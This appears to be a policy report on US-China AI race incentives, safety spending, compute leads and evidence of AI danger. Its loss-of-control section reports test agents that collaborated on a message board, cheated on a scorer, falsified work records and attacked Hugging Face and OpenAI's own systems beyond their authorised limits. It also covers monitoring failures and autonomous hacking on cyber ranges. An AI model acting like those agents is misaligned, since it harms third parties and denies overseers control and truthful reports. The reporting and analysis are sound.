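Waiting could also raise the risk if the rival is careless. When D is 100 and a country thinks its rival's AGI has a 21% chance of disaster and its own a 20% chance, the threshold falls to zero. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". Because of it, the people most afraid of a disaster may race hardest if they trust themselves slightly more than their rivals. Tan finds this reasoning in Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Each side can easily believe it is the safer one, even though at most one of them can be right.

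Tan doubts that a limited accident would slow the race, since it would only make D look larger. But an accident might also persuade governments that AGI is less likely to work. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold would double to 2.5, a real but modest effect for such a large loss of confidence.

Tan prefers two remedies that change the payoffs. Under the first, a developer would forfeit a deposit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. He sets the deposit at 2D. By his equations, D would be enough to eliminate the suicide region, and 2D would make the developer take account of the harm to both countries. He accepts that nobody could deposit the cost of global ruin, so a real deposit could only reduce the problem. It is also hard to see who would collect from the American or Chinese government.

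The second remedy is to share the prize. If the loser receives a share S of the value, the threshold becomes I/[(1 − 2S)π], and a share of 25% doubles it to 2.5. The region closes at a share of 40% when D is 10 and about 49% when D is 100. Sharing would be hard to enforce, because a country with a decisive advantage could keep everything.

Tan also wants inspections, with some reservations. If inspections show that a rival is years from AGI, the leader has time to wait. But a laggard that learns the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. He therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize, so that the laggard has less to fear from losing.

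### When better safety makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that investment in AI safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging faster deployment, even though safety research looks like something both countries should want. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its details may change. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, mentions this paradox.

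In one model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. Making it safer reduces the danger of each use, but may also tempt a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have waited.

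In one example, hostility is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing disaster each time a state uses it, both states hold back, and they deploy the weaker version only if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at once. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Any further improvement would make disaster less likely, because both states would already be deploying their most powerful version.

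This is a reason to be cautious about announcing small safety gains, but a weaker one between enemies. Hostile states deploy dangerous versions of the technology anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. If the United States and China are as hostile as many American officials believe, the case for sharing safety methods with China is stronger.

Hatz also attributes to the draft a warning about closely matched competitors, but the draft's finding depends on how hostile the competitors are and how capable the laggard is. A close race is more dangerous when hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak. When hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, a gap is more dangerous, because the laggard gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely.

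Export controls could create that kind of laggard by leaving China behind but still able to deploy something powerful. Controls that left it much further behind might make it give up the race. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone should help the laggard or hold it back. They suggest that it may work better to reduce hostility, which in their model never makes a disaster more likely.

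### What reducing the risk is worth

These models take the harm from a disaster as an input and don't estimate it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tries to estimate it for human extinction. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

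How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. If s is now the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, Jones's rule is:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses a cautious value of 0.01. He assumes that the risk is 1% and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.018, so the country should spend roughly 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

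Jones's full model gives a much higher figure. Its main case assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now and places no value on future generations. Spending could remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. By his formula, this lowers the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%, so the result depends heavily on the high value the model places on a life.

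If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount to spend falls to 8.3% of GDP. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, reports that the best amount averaged just over 8% across 10 million simulations and was zero in about a third of them, where the risk is negligible or spending does little to reduce it. Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and says this is far above present spending.

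The weakest input is how much risk the spending would remove. Nobody has evidence on how far a trillion dollars would reduce extinction risk, and there may not be enough good researchers to use the money. Jones's 1% risk is lower than the median estimates of 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave in a large survey, but all of these figures are guesses. Delay also has a downside. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI greatly reduces deaths from disease, people should accept fairly large risks to get it.

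Jones's model doesn't include a rival, so a government can't use his figures to decide how many months of its lead to give up. But they weaken the claim that safety costs too much. A country could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on safety research and security without delaying any AI model, unless the work took researchers and chips away from building better ones. Competition still makes the spending less likely. Jones told Gilson that AI laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each can tell itself that the race will go on without it and that it may be safer than the others. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which would raise the money from all the laboratories at once.

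### What the models leave out

The two-state models treat each country as one person with steady preferences, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president also has elections to win. A president may enjoy the benefits of racing within a four-year term and leave the risk to a successor, so the country's decisions may be based on a low C even when its actual C is high. Company executives may also gain much more from winning than the average citizen does. Better estimates of the danger won't correct these incentives unless the people who decide also bear more of the harm.

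Each country also has more than one developer. Tan says his result holds with more players, and it probably fits companies better than states. If one of ten companies waits, the other nine carry on, so waiting barely changes the risk. A government that makes all its companies wait changes the risk much more. It can also require deposits and certificates by law from its own companies, but not from a foreign state. The case for restraint may therefore be much stronger for a government than for any company it regulates.

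Most of the models also end with one winner and leave out middle courses such as Amodei's pacing, which is neither a race nor a pause. Roussel and colleagues suspect that such a third option would be rational only in very specific circumstances, but they haven't modelled it. Gradual progress would probably favour restraint, because the loser of one round would keep a share of the gains, making the prize smaller than in the winner-takes-all cases, and each side could respond if the other sped up.

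Finally, each country in Roussel and colleagues' model knows how far ahead or behind it is and how its rival values the outcomes. Real governments have to guess, and in the world of Trust a wrong guess can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the two countries are level, C is 3, and Beijing would pause if it expected Washington to. Washington puts the chance of a Chinese pause at 40%, below the 48% it needs to justify pausing, so it races. Beijing sees this and races too. Each ends up with −0.03 instead of the 0.50 it would have had if both had paused, and Washington takes Beijing's decision to race as proof that it guessed correctly.

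## How dangerous the technology has proved so far

By December 2026 there was good evidence about hacking but much less about biological weapons, and the evidence on loss of control came mostly from accidents during testing.

### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems. It tests hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability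 advancing?* that a later version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10.

These networks were easy targets because their designers had planted weaknesses that led from one step to the next, the model started with access to them, and nobody defended them. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

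| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's true success rate may be lower than the table shows, because AISI counted only its completed runs. Both models were given the goal of gaining administrative control of the systems in the company's research network, with no instructions on how to do it. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

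The test had several limits. AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public versions carry. The network had automated protection but no people watching it, and one standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the network lacked the old equipment that makes many companies easier to attack. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned, however, that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team.

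The absence of defenders probably matters most. A typical run by the faster model took 15 hours, which would give a good security team time to notice. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems fair for what the models could do with more money or better tools, but it is a poor guide to how often they would succeed against a company that actively defends itself.

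AISI tracks the trend with a larger set of self-contained hacking tasks. For each model it estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. This raises the growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

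Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The abilities of later models are harder to measure. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both trends, but only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't measure how much further its abilities go. Experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. It also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task, which makes models comparable but understates what they can do. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of general software work. The evidence for rapid improvement is strong, but the exact rate is much less certain.

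In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The 2025 version reserves that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI has mixed incentives, because a Critical rating advertises the model's power but also gives the company a reason to restrict it. AISI's later result makes the rating more believable, although AISI tested the model only in a simulation.

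Real attacks have been less sophisticated. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought their tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. AI seems mainly to have made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. That is still a problem for governments, since some organisations with poor security may have escaped only because nobody had time to attack them.

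In late November a cyberattack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, to take several services offline. Payments continued and the department found no evidence that personal details had leaked, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but this was not a completed forensic finding, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. AI-assisted attacks also targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission.

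Nobody has a good measure of how much harm AI has added. The NCSC recorded 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, but that figure covers attacks of every kind. The agency also forecasts that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, which would be much more serious than delayed appointments at a benefits office.

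### Biological weapons

The best direct evidence on biology is a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome. If AI had turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, the trial would very probably have shown it.

A trial of this size could easily miss a smaller effect, though. Suppose AI doubled the share of novices who succeed from 10% to 20%, an increase that would matter to a government worried about a rare attack. If the 153 participants were split evenly, the trial would have only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

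The models have also changed since mid-2025, when they were good at answering long questions about biology but far worse than experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. There seems to be no comparable trial of 2026 models, so the evidence on newer systems comes mainly from their developers. In its June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

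The trial and Anthropic's assessment are consistent, because an experienced team may get useful help from a model that does little for a beginner. The trial is better evidence, though, because it measured what people did, whereas Anthropic was judging its own product against its own threshold. Anthropic had a commercial reason to find the model safe enough to sell, but its case for regulation benefits if people believe AI is dangerous. On this evidence, a serious biological risk is possible but unproven. Since one successful attack could kill a very large number of people, even a small increase in the probability of an attack might justify a fairly expensive safeguard.

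### Loss of control

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents acting against their operator's intentions. It began during an internal OpenAI test in which agents, separate running copies of a model, had to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from agents working on the 198 of 898 tasks that the company's models had never solved.

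Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They shared ways to cheat on the test and divided up the work, with some agents assigning tasks to others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

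About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored. Many had already got the answer by cheating but wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that intruders reached a limited set of its internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and call in outside specialists. OpenAI later added that agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. OpenAI says this did not affect customer data or its products.

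The way the intrusion was detected is at least as worrying as the damage. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received its first decisive alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand its significance.

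OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not applied such monitoring to these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from this incident, so they might work less well in a different one.

Other organisations disclosed similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. In another case, agents reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation.

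AISI also had an incident, which it described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had given agents internet access for a hacking test, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that both Anthropic and OpenAI models were involved. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls and had resumed most of its work by October. Because AISI exists to find such dangers and still failed to contain them, carelessness at one company can't be the whole explanation.

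### How much the incidents prove

These cases show that capable agents sometimes pursue a task well beyond the limits their operators set. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised the problem in their written reasoning, including one that called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Others refused to take part, but of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed how readily they would join in.

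These cases don't show that an AI system wants power or would resist being switched off. Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported in July. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents wrote about falsifying records of their work, they always meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. But an agent can do serious damage without hostile intentions. If the information that the agent Carreira described was looking for had been on a hospital's computers, the same persistence could have put patients at risk.

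The incident also happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had told the agents to exploit software, given them some tasks that may have been impossible, and left out many of the protections it uses for customers. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and software reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suggests that ordinary users face a much smaller risk than the incident alone would imply. The test result is less reassuring for research inside AI companies, where developers may run their newest models with fewer protections.

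The limited damage is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody knows how many comparable tests went well, so the handful of disclosed failures can't give a failure rate. The incidents also don't show how much harder it would be for agents to escape control for good. OpenAI could still end the runs and isolate the model once it understood what was happening. The danger would be different in kind if agents could keep themselves running on computers their developer didn't control.

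Most of the evidence comes from the developers. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' work, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved. OpenAI agreed the questions with them, set the dates and could remove non-public information. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

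METR has since asked for much deeper access in such cases, including permission to run the models and search their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outsiders need this access to find out how the behaviour arose. The broad facts of the Hugging Face case are well supported, since the victim, the developer and outside investigators agree on them. Claims about the causes and how well the new safeguards work still depend largely on what OpenAI has said.

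Experts disagree about what comes next. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet within a year is similarly urgent. But most AI researchers in the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite saw less than an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. The survey is old, and it didn't ask about quite the same thing Amodei warned of. The incidents can't settle the disagreement, because someone who expects catastrophe and someone who expects a series of expensive but manageable accidents would both have predicted something like them.

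### How a dangerous capability spreads

Rival developers match dangerous American capabilities after a delay, and their open-weight models then make those capabilities available to criminals. AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The delay had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

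The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore probably more than seven months behind on long attacks. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few, but they are closer to a real attack.

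If the length of the tasks that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks only about a third to a little over half as long. Lower prices partly offset this disadvantage. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker with a weaker model could afford more attempts.

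AISI warns that its estimate covers only hacking and can't be extended to other abilities. A government therefore can't use it to predict when an open-weight model will be able to help with biological weapons. The estimate also doesn't show how quickly open models will match the sudden improvement that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July AISI and its American counterpart tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was still better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

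Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos. That fits AISI's range, though Anthropic has an interest in making the claim. If a delay of 4 to 7 months applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, an open-weight model could match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and a jump as large as Astra's could take longer to copy. AISI tested Astra with its safeguards off, much as a criminal would run an open-weight model, so the Zero Energy result may be a better guide to that future model than to the Astra customers use today.

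Defenders also benefit from open models. When Hugging Face, an American company, investigated the July attack by American AI agents, it first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack data. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that it said would usually take days.

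## How large the lead is and how scaling changes it

The delay of four to seven months that AISI measured applies only to hacking. For AI in general, the usual estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

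### Why estimates of the lead differ

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains the ECI's method, which comes from educational testing. Epoch estimates how hard each test is and how sharply scores on it rise with ability. It then finds the level of ability that best explains all of a model's scores. This method gives a good result on a hard test more weight than one on an easy test, and it lets Epoch compare models that took different tests.

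Estimates of the lead can differ by months depending on the tests used. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 used early results to put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on the ECI. On another index, from the research firm Artificial Analysis, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. That index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming problems, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. K3 ranked third in the world on that index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from four American companies, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

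Chinese models also do better on tests whose questions are public. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. An American government study in May 2026 found a similar gap. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese developers may be training their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps unintentionally.

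Counting from public release dates probably understates the lead too. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos more than three months before the public did. Because Chinese developers seem to release their models more quickly, ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven, for a total of nine, though the extra two are one writer's guess.

Percentages on leaderboards are harder to interpret. War on the Rocks treats Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as evidence that American leadership has weakened, because the gap on the Arena leaderboard had narrowed from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. But Abiri's figure for a similar ranking was already 1.7% in February 2025, so most of the narrowing seems to have happened by then. Recent estimates in months don't show the lead disappearing. After K3's release, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* still put it at six to eight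 months. Sacks spoke of three to six months in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, but later said six to nine, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation concerned about AI risk.

### Looking back and looking ahead

These figures mostly measure the backward-looking gap, which is how many months ago the American frontier was at a Chinese model's level. The forward-looking gap is the time a Chinese developer will need to reach today's American frontier. The two gaps would be equal if both countries improved steadily and at the same rate. They differ after a sudden jump such as Mythos, because the backward-looking gap doesn't reflect the jump until a Chinese model reaches that level.

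scaling01 estimated K3's ECI score at 155.5 and Mythos Preview's at 161. Looking back, K3 was about five months behind. Looking ahead, the trend for Chinese models as a group reached 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. The steeper trends of Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, reached it in late December 2026, after nearly nine months. The uncertainty is large, with a range for Z.ai alone of 6.6 to 12.5 months.

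A government that wants to know how long it has to repair software before a rival has a model comparable to Mythos needs the forward-looking figure. That figure is a forecast, which assumed that Chinese developers would keep improving at their usual rate. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later because of new American limits on renting compute abroad. However, a single skill can spread sooner than general ability, as hacking seems to have done with GLM-5.3.

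### Turning compute into months

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress found that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with compute in the past, the institute estimates that this chip advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving about 6.5 months, which is close to the gap that Epoch measures.

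Each step up in ability requires a multiple of the previous compute, so what matters is how many times the advantage has doubled. Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 ÷ 4 is 3.25:

lead from compute = 3.25 months × number of doublings

Distillation's 6.5 months are therefore worth two doublings, or four times as many chips, the same figure 80,000 Hours gives. Halving American compute would remove one doubling, reducing the advantage from 16 times to 8 and the lead from compute alone from 13 months to 9.75. The remaining lead would be 3.25 months if distillation still made up 6.5 months, or about 4.9 months if it made up half of the 9.75.

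The estimated lead depends heavily on the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3 to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. The table converts each ratio into a lead in months, at 3.25 months per doubling.

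| American advantage in compute | Doublings | Lead from compute alone (months) | Lead after distillation wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times (Federal Reserve) | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 9 times (Parrack) | 3.2 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| 16 times (Institute for Progress) | 4.0 | 13.0 | 6.5 |

The two lower ratios predict a shorter lead than any measured on the ECI. The comparison between top developers may be the right one, since national totals include chips that never train a frontier model. A doubling may also be worth more than 3.25 months. Astral Codex Ten treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. Or distillation may contribute less than 6.5 months. The institute's numbers fit the measured gap well, but this could be luck, since the prediction is the difference between two uncertain estimates.

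The conversion also assumes that both sides use their chips equally well. Chinese developers have found some impressive ways to save compute, but ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason to expect developers with fewer chips to find such methods faster. Developers with more chips can run more experiments, and when a Chinese company publishes a better method, American companies can use it too.

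China could also change the ratio by pooling its chips. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 China had about 15% of the world's advanced AI compute but that DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the group's scenario, Beijing combines enough chips to give a single project 10% of the world's compute, while the largest American project has 15 to 20%. That advantage of 1.5 to 2 times would give the American project a lead of only about two to three months. Parrack lists this as the first objection to relying on a national advantage in compute. The United States could respond by pooling its own chips, but only if competing companies agreed or the government forced them.

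The figure of 3.25 months per doubling of compute depends on the speed of progress. It implies that the frontier moves as fast as it would if compute grew about 13-fold a year and nothing else improved. Developers don't add chips that quickly, so part of the progress must come from better methods and data. If those improvements stopped, each doubling of compute would be worth more months of progress.

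### What copying is worth

Distillation helps most with the expensive later stages of training. American developers have no better model to learn from, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is trained to repeat the approaches that worked. Qian cites an estimate that the later stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. A follower can instead train on solutions a stronger model has already produced. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The experiment shows that distillation works for a small model far weaker than its teacher, but not how much it helps a large model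 already close to the frontier.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes three other uses of American models: writing new practice material, removing errors from training data, and grading a Chinese model's answers during reinforcement learning. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies may have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek's R1 model probably used only 6.4 billion tokens of example solutions. CNAS says each company's share would exceed DeepSeek's total "by orders of magnitude", but by its own figures an equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large. In September Anthropic reported a much bigger total, more than 180 million messages collected by five companies in five months.

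Others think distillation matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, which distils models itself, argues that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Chinese experts could also write the training data, at a higher price. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation can help developers catch up faster, but calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic described "very mixed". CNAS has a partial answer to the point about reinforcement learning. A model with a better start can solve more of the practice problems, so it learns more from them. If American models also grade the answers, they help with reinforcement learning directly.

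Nobody can currently settle this by measurement. CNAS says an analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The 6.5-month estimate is therefore an informed guess. Saif Khan, a former Institute for Progress author, told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. This agrees with the institute's estimate but may not be independent of it. The parties to the dispute are not neutral. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation by Chinese companies, while Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design.

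ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. Chinese developers can copy methods that Americans have already shown to work, hire people who know them, or buy the same training material months later for much less. Some of this would be very hard to stop. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team had little public information, but it knew that such a system was possible.

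The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Anthropic's claim that the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. With no distillation, the lead would be about 13 months. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China gets nearly a quarter of its compute by renting abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. Losing all of that would raise the American compute advantage from 16 times to about 29 times and add nearly three months to the lead, bringing it to about 16 months. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of roughly 170 times, so the top of Anthropic's range looks very optimistic unless something else slows China down.

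### How scaling protects a lead and also erodes it

The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch expects the cost to pass $1 billion by 2027, according to CNAS. Few organisations can pay that much. But the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability falls quickly because chips become cheaper and methods improve.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of rising compute efficiency. As the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls, more developers can afford it, which they call the *access effect*. Every developer also gets a better model for the same money, which they call the *performance effect*. The biggest spenders therefore still tend to reach each new ability first, and others reach it later.

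How much later depends on how fast the required compute falls, which is very uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, compares models' training compute with their scores. One way of averaging the data suggests that the compute required for a given score falls 60-fold a year, another suggests 16-fold, and the author expects about 20-fold over the next year. A commenter on the essay thought the main estimate too high and an older figure of threefold too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that different assumptions can change some such estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

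The table shows how long two followers would need to match a new frontier model if their own compute never grew. One has a sixteenth of the leader's compute, which is the institute's estimate for Chinese developers, and the other has a thousandth, equivalent to spending $1 million when the leader spends $1 billion.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Follower with 1/16 of the compute | Follower with 1/1,000 of the compute |
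|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30 months | 75 months |
| 20-fold | 11 months | 28 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 20 months |

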